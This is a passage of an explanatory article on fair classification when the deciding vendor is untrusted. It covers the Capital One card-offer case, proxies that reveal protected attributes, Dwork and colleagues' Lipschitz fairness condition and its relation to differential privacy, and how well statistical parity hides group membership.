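# Fair Classification When the Vendor Is Not Trusted: Protecting People's Sensitive Attributes in Decision Pipelines

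## What is an untrusted vendor, and why is deleting the protected attribute not enough?

Fair classification is a field of computer science that studies how to sort people, such as loan applicants a bank accepts or rejects, without discriminating by race, sex, health or some other protected attribute. Much of the work assumes that the decision-maker means well and only needs a method. A smaller line of research deals with cases where the vendor, the party that wants people sorted, may pry into sensitive data, put profit before fairness, or lie about what it does. The task is then to keep the vendor's decisions fair while limiting what it can learn about the people it decides on. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) set out the problem in this form and took its main example from a newspaper.

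### The card-offer case

The newspaper story was *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, an investigation by Steel and Angwin (2010) for The Wall Street Journal. They found that Capital One was using a tracking company called x+1 to choose which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. When a visitor opened the page, x+1 scanned the data passing between the visitor's computer and the site, looked up the computer's ZIP code, and used a scheme from the market researcher Nielsen to place the visitor in one of 66 demographic segments. It then looked for similar Capital One customers and guessed which cards would appeal to the visitor, who had not typed anything. Researchers call this classification, which means using a rule to map each individual to an outcome, in this case a segment and, through the segment, a card offer.

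The newspaper asked eight people to try it. A mother in Colorado Springs was placed in "White Picket Fences", a segment with a median household income of $53,901, and saw some of Capital One's least generous cards, which the bank meant for people with "average" credit. A Colorado building contractor was placed in "God's Country" (median income $86,724) and saw a single platinum card with no annual fee and an introductory interest rate of zero. Capital One replied that it was only suggesting products and that visitors could apply for any card. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission told the reporters that suggestions are legal in themselves. Suggestions can break the law if they amount to steering, which means guiding members of a protected group towards more expensive credit despite their good records.

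x+1 said that its credit-card services used no data on gender, ethnicity or age. Yet "White Picket Fences" came with an age range, 25 to 44. Another tester, a white woman in North Carolina with a Black husband, bristled when her segment's profile suggested that she might buy rap music and read a hip-hop magazine. Eight testers say little about how often this sort of thing happened, but they do show that a characteristic missing from the inputs can turn up again in the output.

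### The parties, and what there is to distrust

Dwork and colleagues describe the case with three roles. The individuals are the visitors. The data owner, x+1, holds their records and classifies them. The vendor, Capital One, acts on the result and can state its business preferences through a loss function, a table of the loss it assigns to each outcome for each person. A regulator, or perhaps a civil rights organisation, supplies the fairness requirement from outside. Dwork and colleagues assume that the data owner is trustworthy, which is a large assumption in this example because x+1's clients paid it between $30,000 and $200,000 a month.

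*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) does not rely on a trusted data owner. People interact with the vendor (the "modeler") and a regulator, such as a data protection authority, and neither the vendor nor the regulator may read anyone's protected attributes.

A vendor can be untrusted in several ways. It may be curious, following the agreed procedure but trying to learn what it can from everything it receives. Cryptographers call such a party semi-honest. The privacy proof in *Blind Justice* covers this behaviour, provided that the vendor and regulator do not collude. A vendor may also mean well but be careless, and a breach can expose whatever it has stored.

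A profit-seeking vendor may have no interest in anybody's race. It wants the rule that earns the most, even if that rule shuts out a group. Keeping the attribute secret does little to restrain the vendor, since it never needed the attribute.

A cheating vendor violates the procedure. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a company that obtains a certificate for a fair model and then makes its real decisions with a different one. They concede that no simple technical measure prevents this. Under their remedy, a person who has received a decision can ask the regulator to check it against the certified model. This catches the vendor only if someone requests a check and the two models give that person different decisions.

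How much harm a curious vendor can do depends on what it receives, and the arrangements differ a good deal:

| What the vendor receives | Example | What it can still try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw records | Application forms or purchase histories, perhaps without the protected attribute | Infer the attribute from everything else |
| Cleaned records | Records that a data owner has altered to remove traces of the attribute | Look for traces that the cleaning missed |
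| Outcomes | The segment or offer for each visitor | Infer the attribute from who got what |
| A trained model | A scoring rule that someone else fitted to people's data | Probe the rule for facts about those people |
| Aggregate statistics | Approval rates by group | Work back to individuals where groups are small |

Real systems do not always fit one row. In principle, Capital One needed only an outcome, but the code that Steel and Angwin captured between the contractor's computer and the bank's site also contained his town, education and income level. Even the outcome alone was informative. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a privacy advocacy group, calculated that the contractor's segment and his small town together narrowed him to one of about 64 people in the world.

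A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian users. The model identified the user's gender correctly in 76% of cases, compared with 50% for random draws from census proportions. Its predictions of income were barely better than chance.

### Six discriminatory practices

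The "Catalog of Evils", an appendix to *Fairness Through Awareness*, lists practices that a fairness rule ought to prevent. The plainest is explicit discrimination, in which the vendor checks whether someone belongs to a protected group and gives members a worse outcome. The vendor can also replace that check with a test on other data that is equivalent in practice, which Dwork and colleagues call discrimination based on redundant encoding. Its best-known form is redlining, in which a company denies or limits financial services in whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour.

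The catalogue then widens redlining to include any segment in which the group is over-represented, even if its members are a minority there. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a city and 30% of one market segment. A vendor that drops the segment excludes members of the group at three times the rate of the average resident, yet it can still point out that 70% of the people it dropped were not members. It is hard to tell from such a pattern whether the vendor meant to exclude the group. For instance, when Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, the service area in some cities left out mostly Black ZIP codes. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, lists this episode among the harms of automated systems.

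Two further entries involve a vendor that is willing to lose money, so a regulator who relied on the vendor's self-interest to keep it honest would miss both. In the self-fulfilling prophecy, the vendor deliberately picks members of a group who are likely to default, so that the group builds up a bad record that then justifies turning it away. A vendor can get a similar result with less effort by picking members of the group at random while choosing everybody else with care. In reverse tokenism, a bank refuses one obviously excellent applicant from outside the group and can then point to that refusal when a member complains of discrimination.

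### Why deleting the attribute fails

Deleting race or sex from the records is called "fairness through blindness" or "fairness through unawareness". It stops explicit discrimination by a vendor that has no other source for the attribute. It does little against other forms of discrimination, because other data often contain the same information.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) illustrates this with a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loan records that don't include skin colour. The system learns that people from one postcode tended to default, and marks down new applicants from there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the bank now treats people differently by origin, perhaps without knowing it. Online histories make the problem harder because the information that reveals a protected attribute can be spread across several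 fields. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that used the stated preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, which he could not have prevented by clearing his own profile.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clue gives away. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works at the lending company Upstart, uses it to decide when a feature counts as a proxy. Let π be the group's share of the population, and let B be the number of times more common some value is among members than among non-members. For a person with that value,

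odds of membership = B × π / (1 − π)

If a value is 19 times more common among a group's members than among other people, someone with that value has a 95% probability of being a member when the group is half the population, and about 37% when it is 3%. Several weak clues can together be strong evidence. Suppose a group is 10% of the population and five purchases are each twice as common among its members. If the purchases are independent among members and among non-members, someone who made all five has odds of membership of 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%. Real purchases are correlated, so the gain is smaller, but a browsing or shopping history contains far more than five clues.

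A feature can reveal some people's group membership even if its overall correlation with the group is weak. Sharma describes a feature that is 0 for every non-member and 1 for a few members. Anyone with a 1 must be a member, and a flexible model can learn to treat those few people differently.

A classifier can infer sensitive attributes from ordinary shopping data. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, using about 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 US customers and the customers' own answers about themselves. They reduced each history to a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each of 1,619 product categories, then trained a simple classifier on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random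 non-member; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 for identifying female customers and 0.81 for identifying Black customers. For gender, a random 15% of the categories was enough to give an AUC above 0.8.

The AUC for diabetes was only 0.61, but the survey had asked about everyone in the household. Among customers who lived alone and did not share their account, it rose to 0.82. This figure is uncertain because only 61 such customers reported diabetes, and the test set would have held about a fifth of them. It is still plausible that purchases can reveal diabetes, since customers who bought a needle disposal container had more than seven times the estimated odds of having it.

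An AUC of 0.81 does not mean the vendor knows any particular customer's race. Only 354 people in the sample reported being Black, and with a group that small, many of the people the classifier picks would not belong to it. But a vendor can steer a group without being certain about each member, because it only needs to treat the group differently on average.

Names can reveal more than shopping does. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, drew equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters from Florida's records and asked language models for each person's race. Given only the full name and county, the best model was right 84% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A lender that deletes the race column but keeps the name column therefore does little to hide people's race.

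Protected attributes are harder to recover from some other datasets. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to recover gender from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card records and reached an AUC of at most 0.65. They describe reconstruction "with high fidelity", which overstates a result that close to guessing. Commercial inferences can also be inaccurate. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) cites an earlier finding that major data brokers averaged 24.4% accuracy on inferences involving gender and age bracket. Whether deletion works therefore depends on what else is in the file, and someone has to compare the file with the attribute to find out.

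### Fairness needs the attribute

The usual definitions of fairness between groups have the same difficulty. Let A be a person's group (0 or 1), Ŷ the decision (1 if favourable), and Y the actual outcome, such as whether the person would repay a loan.

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, asks that each group receive each outcome at the same rate. For a yes-or-no decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

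If 30 of 100 women and 60 of 200 men see the good card offer, both rates are 30% and parity holds. Parity doesn't depend on who within each group gets the offer, so a vendor running the self-fulfilling prophecy can pass. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) also object, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, that if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect prediction of who will repay.

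Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like. Among people who would repay, the approval rate (the true positive rate) must be the same in both groups, and so must the approval rate among people who would default (the false positive rate):

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A lender that approves 80% of would-be repayers and 10% of would-be defaulters in each group satisfies this. But if 90% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, the lender approves 73% of the first group and 45% of the second, which violates statistical parity.

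Both formulas contain A, so evaluating either requires knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to which group. The correction method that Hardt and colleagues propose also uses A at every decision.

A vendor should not ask about race or sex if it is to avoid treating people differently because of them, but somebody has to ask in order to find out whether its decisions fall harder on one group. *Blind Justice* centres on this dilemma. People have good reason to withhold the attribute from a vendor that might use it against them, since it is the one thing the vendor needs for the first practice in the catalogue. Sometimes the law also bars the vendor from asking. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) recounts that US credit law originally restricted the collection of demographic data to stop lenders who meant to discriminate.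 The online lending platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) had to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses for auditing.

Privacy has an exact definition of its own. Differential privacy limits how far one person's data can affect anything that a computation releases. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

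P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

If ε = 0.1 and an output has a 10% probability with one version of a person's record, its probability with any other version is between about 9% and 11%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but adds more noise to the results.

Differential privacy limits how much a release adds to a person's risk from being in the database, but not what others can infer about that person from general patterns. A differentially private study of Amazon purchases could still find that people who buy needle containers are more likely to have diabetes, because that pattern doesn't depend on any single customer. A vendor could then infer that the next person who buys one is likely to have diabetes. Differential privacy also doesn't make decisions fair. A lender could train a model with differential privacy and still use it to redline.

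## How can a rule about similar people restrain a vendor nobody trusts?

A regulator can restrict the decisions a vendor receives even though it cannot see the vendor's motives. Dwork and colleagues propose requiring that two people who are similar for the task at hand have similar chances of each outcome. The trusted data owner applies this rule when classifying everyone, and gives the vendor only the outcomes.

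### Similar people, similar chances

The rule needs a similarity metric d(x, y), which is zero when two people x and y are alike for the task and grows as they differ. Two people may be similar as loan applicants but very different as candidates for a nursing job, so each task needs its own metric. The regulator supplies the metric, and Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision. It may take protected attributes into account, which is the "awareness" in their title. For instance, some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which in effect changes whom those students count as similar to.

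The classifier M gives each person x a set of probabilities M(x), one for each outcome, and the data owner draws the outcome at random. The fairness rule is a Lipschitz condition, the mathematical name for a limit on how fast something may change:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y

Here D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

A strict yes-or-no rule for loans has to switch from refusal to acceptance somewhere, and two nearly identical people on either side of that line get opposite results. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that if people's data fill a connected region, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition give everyone the same answer. A rule that decides partly by chance can instead raise the probability of acceptance gradually, but two identical applicants, each with a 50%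 chance, will then get different results half the time. Ben-David and colleagues also note that two people are enough to prove a violation. With a randomised rule, the proof requires their probabilities, which the applicants never see.

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The first is total variation:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over all outcomes a

For a yes-or-no decision, this is simply the difference between two people's chances of acceptance. The second is the log-ratio distance:

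D_∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of |ln(P(a) / Q(a))|

Under this version, no outcome may be more than e^d times as likely for one person as for the other.

Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.2, and the vendor wants the first accepted and the second refused. It counts either mistake as a loss of 1. Let p be the first applicant's chance of acceptance and q the second's. Total variation requires only that p − q be at most 0.2, so the data owner could choose 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0. The log-ratio distance limits the ratio for refusals as well as acceptances:

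p ≤ e^0.2 × q and 1 − q ≤ e^0.2 × (1 − p)

The gap is largest when both hold with equality, at p = e^0.2 / (1 + e^0.2), or about 0.55, and q of about 0.45. This gives the vendor a gap of about 10 percentage points, half of what total variation allows.

Total variation allows the first applicant a 20% chance of acceptance while the second has none. The log-ratio distance does not, because it limits the ratio between their chances, so if one applicant has no chance, the other can't have one either. If the vendor considered accepting the second applicant ten times worse than refusing the first, its best option under the log-ratio distance would be to refuse both.

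For very different people, the log-ratio distance is looser than these numbers suggest. At distance 3, it allows one person about a 95% chance of an outcome and the other about 5%. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a metric used with it has to put very different people at a distance close to 1. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the log-ratio version may be the better choice for this reason.

### The vendor can ask for anything

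The vendor's wishes enter through its loss function, written L(x, a) for person x and outcome a. Writing M(x)(a) for the probability that x gets outcome a, the data owner solves this problem:

minimise the average over all x of Σ M(x)(a) × L(x, a), summed over outcomes a
subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It always has a solution, since giving everyone the same probabilities satisfies every constraint. But it can get large, because a thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs and a million make about 500 billion. The solution also covers only the people included when it was computed, so the data owner needs another method for newcomers.

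Nobody has to inspect the vendor's loss function for prejudice, because it only determines which rule is chosen from those that already satisfy the fairness constraints. If the metric puts a certain woman and a certain man at distance zero, they must have the same probability of being accepted, even if the vendor assigns an enormous loss to accepting any woman. The same holds if the vendor attaches the loss to a postcode or shopping habit that stands in for sex. Within the constraints, the vendor can still pursue its business. For example, one advertiser can look for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit, both under the same metric.

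The constraints also discourage reverse tokenism, because a bank that wants to turn away one excellent applicant for show has to lower the chances of similar applicants too.

The guarantee holds whatever the vendor does with the outcome, as long as the vendor has no other information about the person. If the data owner supplies only a market segment and the vendor uses any rule to turn segments into card offers, the probability of each offer still satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Capital One's site also received other details, and a bank that combines these with the segment makes a new classification that the data owner has not constrained.

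### Differential privacy as a special case

The log-ratio version has the same form as differential privacy. Suppose the "people" are whole databases, the outcomes are the answers a database's keeper might release, and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that are in only one of them. Two databases that differ by adding or removing one record are then at distance ε, so the Lipschitz condition requires that no answer be more than e^ε times as likely from one as from the other, which is the definition of differential privacy.

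The vendor corresponds to an analyst in privacy who wants the most accurate answer possible, and the metric limits how accurate that answer can be. The metric is easy to write down in privacy, where it only counts records, but fairness has no such default.

Dwork and colleagues take a faster method from privacy research, the exponential mechanism, for cases where the linear program is too slow. It replaces each person x with a stand-in y from the same population, and nearby people are the likeliest stand-ins:

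P(y stands in for x) = e^(−d(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of e^(−d(x, y)) over every person y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The vendor can then apply any rule to the stand-in.

They state that this mechanism satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the log-ratio distance, but with this formula it can fail to. For two people, x and x′, the numerators in their chances of getting a given stand-in differ by a factor of at most e^d(x, x′), because d obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third person is never shorter). However, the denominator Z also changes with x, by up to the same factor. The argument therefore guarantees only that the log-ratio distance is at most 2d(x, x′), while the condition requires at most d(x, x′).

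A small example shows that the problem can occur. Suppose one person is at distance 1 from a cluster of ten practically identical people. That person gets themselves as a stand-in with a probability of about 21%, while each person in the cluster gets that same stand-in with a probability of about 3.5%. The ratio is 6.0, but the condition allows at most e, or about 2.7.

Halving the exponent to give e^(−d(x, y)/2) fixes this and lowers the ratio in the example to about 2.5. The privacy literature already accounts for the factor of two. *PCOR* (2021) quotes the mechanism's original privacy theorem with the 2 in it, and *Not All Attributes are Created Equal* (2018) proves the halved version for privacy based on a metric. The original formula works when Z is the same for everyone. *Generalized Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2016) shows that, in that case, the halved version uses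 only half of its nominal privacy budget.

The vendor's loss here is the average distance between people and their stand-ins. It depends on the metric's doubling dimension, which is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball of people. Roughly, k counts the independent ways people can differ. Dwork and colleagues prove that if k is fixed and people are not packed too closely together, the average loss stays below a constant however large the population is. Halving the exponent changes only the value of that constant.

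The constant grows very quickly with k. They also prove that for some populations every mechanism satisfying the log-ratio condition has a loss at least proportional to k, and leave the gap between the two bounds open. In *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff*, Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2024) settle a related question by showing that when the points fill a ball in k-dimensional space, the lowest achievable worst-case loss grows in proportion to k until it is comparable to the size of the ball. They achieve this loss by running the halved exponential mechanism on a thinned-out set of points. A vendor would therefore lose much less under a metric built from a few financial measures than under one in which people differ in hundreds of ways.

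### When similar treatment gives equal rates

The Lipschitz condition protects pairs of people, but a regulator may also want to know what it does for groups. For a protected group S and everyone else, T, this depends on the Earthmover distance between S and T. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the population, the Earthmover distance is the least average distance the earth must be carried to turn one pile into the other.

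Dwork and colleagues prove that, under total variation and with no distance between people above 1, the largest gap in acceptance rates that any Lipschitz classifier can produce between S and T is exactly the Earthmover distance between them. The upper bound comes from pairing members of S with members of T, as the Earthmover distance does. Within each pair, the chances of acceptance differ by at most the distance between the two people, and averaging over the pairs gives the limit for the groups. Under the log-ratio distance, the largest gap is at most the Earthmover distance and may be smaller.

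Suppose that 30% of S and 70% of T have high credit scores, and that the metric puts two people at distance 0 if they have the same kind of score and at distance 0.6 if they don't. Making one group's mix of scores match the other's means moving 40% of the group a distance of 0.6, so the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The acceptance rates can therefore differ by up to 24 percentage points. If both groups had the same mix of scores, the Earthmover distance would be zero and the condition would guarantee statistical parity.

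Parity without the Lipschitz condition is a weak restraint, as the self-fulfilling prophecy shows. Suppose 100 members of S and 900 non-members apply for loans, and 30% of each group would repay. A vendor that must accept 30% of each group can choose the 270 non-members who would repay and 30 members of S who would not. The acceptance rates match, but the vendor now has a record in which every borrower from S defaulted. Dwork and colleagues had heard of something similar in hiring, where auditors checked that firms interviewed enough minority candidates, but firms took less care to invite the strongest ones.

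This plan fails under a metric that puts likely repayers close together regardless of group, because good applicants from S must then have nearly the same chances as good applicants from T. The vendor could still favour bad risks, but it would have to do so among the other 900 applicants too.

Similar damage can come from ignorance rather than malice. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, the most talented students in S go into engineering, while in T they go into finance. An employer that looks for finance graduates in both groups can hire at equal rates and still miss the most talented people in S.

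The Lipschitz condition can still allow discrimination when the metric places most of S far from most of T. Suppose the metric divides 100 members of S and 900 of T by credit score into two distant clusters, and the low-score cluster contains 90 people from each group. Showing this cluster a worse offer seems defensible, but a lender that dislikes S can instead show it a hostile message that drives customers away. The lender then loses 90% of S and only 10% of T without violating the condition.

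### Fair affirmative action

A regulator might therefore insist on parity even when the metric puts the groups far apart. Simply adding parity to the linear program can force nearly everyone to get the same chances, whatever the vendor prefers. For example, if all of S is in the low-score cluster, S must get the same mix of offers as T, and members of T in that cluster must get what S gets.

Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise called fair affirmative action. It keeps parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relaxes it between groups. The data owner first matches each member of S to a random counterpart in T. The matching must spread S evenly over T and give similar members of S similar chances of each counterpart. Among such matchings, the data owner picks the one with the smallest average distance. It then solves the linear program for T alone, adding the vendor's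 losses for the people matched to each member of T to that member's own loss. Each member of S gets the treatment of their counterpart.

The result satisfies parity up to the error the matching allows. A member of S and a member of T may now have chances further apart than the metric permits, but the average excess is no more than the average distance in the matching. The data owner can also leave out the losses for S, so the vendor has no say in how S is treated.

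Dwork and colleagues argue that this protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy, because the matching discourages pairing people who are far apart. It can fail when one group scores lower throughout. Suppose two members of S score 0.1 and 0.2, two members of T score 0.3 and 0.4, and distance is the difference in scores. Matching weaker with weaker and stronger with stronger gives two distances of 0.2. The opposite matching gives 0.3 and 0.1, which is the same total, so the program does not favor matching the best of S with the best of T. They also suggest changing the metric so that the strongest members of S count as similar to the strongest members of T, which handles this case better. This makes sense if S scores lower because its members had fewer opportunities.

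### Who can supply the metric?

This approach depends on a metric of similarity between people that hardly anyone has. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the assumption that one is available is among the most challenging aspects of their work. They note that institutions already use rough metrics, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for admissions, and want these metrics made public. Where the true similarity between people is unknown, they would accept the best approximation that society agrees on.

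Critics doubt that society can agree on which people count as similar. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that similarity between people is essentially contested, meaning it has several reasonable meanings, and that papers on the subject tend to play this down. Ben-David and colleagues say that the approach "outsources" the question of what is fair to whoever finds the similarity metric. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) observes that defining the metric seems to require solving a hard fairness problem first.

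Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, develops the objection furthest. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet capable applicants can still complain of unfairness. Deciding which differences matter also takes a moral judgment. In his example, two applicants have similar grades and test scores but one comes from a poorer family, and the metric puts them 0.01 apart only because someone has decided that family wealth should not count. Some values may also have no common scale. When it is hard to choose between two candidates, slightly improving one often leaves the choice just as hard, which should not happen if a single number could capture their merits.

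These are strong reasons not to treat the Lipschitz condition as a definition of fairness, but weaker reasons not to use it to restrain a vendor. Most vendors need customers and will not reject everyone. Dwork and colleagues also leave the metric to a regulator or public debate so that the vendor does not make the moral judgment. But the condition does not restrain a vendor that writes the metric itself, since the vendor can declare the people it wants to exclude to be very different from everyone else.

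### Asking people who is similar to whom

One reply to the critics is that people may recognise similarity even if they cannot write a formula for it. Dwork and colleagues had already asked how few questions to an expert panel would be enough to approximate the right metric. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, worked out a procedure in which a fair-minded human arbiter mostly answers easy questions, such as whether person a is more like b or c, and only occasionally gives a distance as a number.

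Her method underestimates distances, which is safe because it makes the constraint on the vendor stricter than necessary. Any classifier that satisfies the estimated metric therefore also satisfies the true one. She estimates distances using a reference person. If one applicant is 0.5 from this person and another is 0.2 away, then by the triangle inequality the two applicants are at least 0.3 apart, so she uses 0.3. The true distance could be as much as 0.7, so the vendor may lose a good deal of freedom. Adding more reference people and taking the largest estimate for each pair reduces this loss.

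The easy questions rank everyone by distance from the reference person, and a few numerical answers are then enough to assign a distance to everyone on the list. For 1,000 applicants, the ranking takes roughly 10,000 easy questions per reference person, and assigning distances takes a few dozen hard ones if an error of 0.05 is acceptable. Ilvento's main results assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree, with consistent answers and no explicit bias. She also gives a version that tolerates bounded errors in the numerical answers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. Fleisher replies that human errors are often systematic. If arbiters share an unconscious bias against a group, the metric will contain it, and asking more questions will not remove it.

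Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, avoid learning the metric at all. They assume only that a panel can score a small random sample of pairs, and they make no assumption about the metric's form. With so little information, no method can protect every pair, so they protect averages. They choose a large collection C of comparisons, each of which is a set of pairs of people. For every comparison in C, the classifier's predictions f must satisfy

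average of |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ average of d(x, x′) + τ

where τ is a small allowance for error. They call this metric multifairness.

If C compared only whole racial groups, and one group had better credit on average, a lender could rank that group's unqualified members above the other group's qualified ones. Kim and colleagues therefore want C to include every subgroup that a simple enough computation can pick out, such as by a short combination of features. The number of scored pairs they need grows only with the logarithm of the size of C, so squaring the number of comparisons doubles the sample. The sample must be larger if some comparisons cover only a small share of the pairs.

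A guarantee about averages still protects many individuals. If the pairs in some comparison are 0.02 apart on average and τ is 0.03, then the predictions for at least three quarters of those pairs differ by at most 0.2 more than the metric allows, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a vendor can mistreat a subgroup that is too small or too complicated to appear in C. Kim and colleagues prove that this weakness is hard to avoid, because an algorithm given substantially fewer samples than their method uses must in some cases produce nearly useless predictions. Standard cryptographic assumptions also imply that no efficient method works well for every possible C.

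This approach suits cases where the vendor is not trusted, because the panel can use protected attributes that the party training the classifier never sees. The vendor also doesn't have to be the one training the classifier. Kim and colleagues suggest that an advertising platform could let advertisers state their ideal policy and then adjust it to meet the condition. Someone would still have to trust the platform and the panel, and the results from Kim and colleagues were purely theoretical.

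### The state of the method in 2026

Researchers have since made more progress on enforcing a metric than on finding one. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) lists work that extends the Lipschitz condition to sequential decisions, as well as methods for proving that a neural network satisfies it. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies the condition to pairs of questions and answer options, but starts from a metric someone has already supplied. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with networks of people in which only some similarities are known.

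Attempts to get the metric from people have been more modest. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts struggle to quantify who deserves similar treatment, and uses judgments about pairs instead. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) collected human judgments on a task of predicting who would reoffend and tried to infer the participants' metrics from those judgments. This approach assumes that people's judgments follow the metric they believe in, which is doubtful if Fleisher is right about unconscious bias.

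Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, also ask an expert whether person i is more like j or k, but allow for mistakes. In their model, errors are common when j and k are about equally far from i and rare when one is much closer. They assume that the true metric is a weighted straight-line distance between people's features, and they prove that their estimated weights approach the true ones as the number of people grows. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric and tested them under the true one. Across two artificial datasets and three real ones, on employment, credit card default and diabetes, the two fairness scores differed by at most 0.6%.

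No human judged similarity in these tests. Olson and colleagues generated the "true" metrics at random and simulated the experts' answers, even for the real datasets. For each artificial dataset of 120 people, the simulated expert answered roughly 840,000 questions, about half of all those possible. Olson and colleagues describe such questions as reasonable to collect, but they also say the difficulty of obtaining a metric has so far prevented widespread adoption of the approach. No panel could answer that many questions, and a lender has far more than 120 applicants.

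## Does a fair decision hide a person's group from the vendor?

A vendor that receives only outcomes, such as a market segment for each visitor, can still try to work out who belongs to a protected group. An outcome reveals information about a person's group only if the groups receive it at different rates, so a fairness rule that limits those differences also limits what the vendor can infer. How well this works depends on the rule and on what else the vendor knows.

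### Exact parity hides the group

Let S be the protected group and a an outcome. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who received a belongs to S is

P(S | a) = P(a | S) × P(S) / P(a)

Under statistical parity, members of S receive outcome a at the same rate as everyone else, so P(a | S) equals P(a) and the two cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving P(S | a) = P(S). If S makes up 10% of visitors, it also makes up 10% of those who see the good card offer and 10% of those who don't. This holds however many postcodes or purchases went into the decision.

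In Dwork and colleagues' version of this result, if two groups' rates are nearly equal, a person who received a given outcome is almost equally likely to come from either group. That can't be right for groups of different sizes, since in the example the probabilities are 10% and 90%. Approximate parity is also weaker than it looks when an outcome is rare. If an offer reaches 2% of S and 1% of everyone else, the gap is only one percentage point, but seeing the offer doubles the odds that someone is in S.

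Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, measured how much such gaps reveal. They score an attacker by the share of each group it identifies correctly, averaged over the two groups, so that guessing earns 50% even when one group is much larger. They prove that the best possible score from yes-or-no decisions alone is

½ × (1 + the gap between the groups' acceptance rates)

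The rare offer above would give a score of just 50.5%. This average says little about the few people who actually received the offer.

They then attacked models trained without race or sex on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, medical care and photographs of faces. The attacker saw only the decisions and scored 53% to 62% for race and 55% to 78% for sex. The scores fell to about 50% after they retrained the models to satisfy parity. Parity reduced the models' accuracy by 15% on the income data and 5% on the medical data.

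A vendor that sees a numerical score can learn more than one that sees only a yes or no. On the income data, the attacker's result for sex was 68% with scores and 58% with decisions. Hiding the group from a vendor that sees scores requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) adds that the most sophisticated attacks use a model's internal representation of each person, which a vendor doesn't have if it receives only outcomes.

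### Parity does not hide subgroups

Dwork and colleagues show the limits of parity with an example. An advertiser wants to reach people with HIV, a protected attribute, and especially those who have developed AIDS. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have HIV, and 20 of them have AIDS. Parity lets the advertisement reach 10% of the people with HIV, provided it also reaches 10% of everyone else. The advertiser then minimises its loss by giving all ten places for people with HIV to those who have AIDS.

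| | People | See the advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIV and AIDS | 20 | 10 |
| HIV without AIDS | 80 | 0 |
| No HIV | 9,900 | 990 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The chance that a viewer has HIV is 1%, the same as in the whole population. But the chance that a viewer has AIDS is also 1%, up from 0.2%. If the advertiser already knows from another source that a viewer has HIV, it can be certain that the viewer has AIDS.

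The advertiser can also use parity to exclude people. In a second version of the example, the data owner puts all 20 people with AIDS in one segment and adds 1,980 people without HIV to preserve parity. The advertiser can avoid everyone with AIDS by refusing the whole segment, although only 1% of the people it refuses have the disease. It
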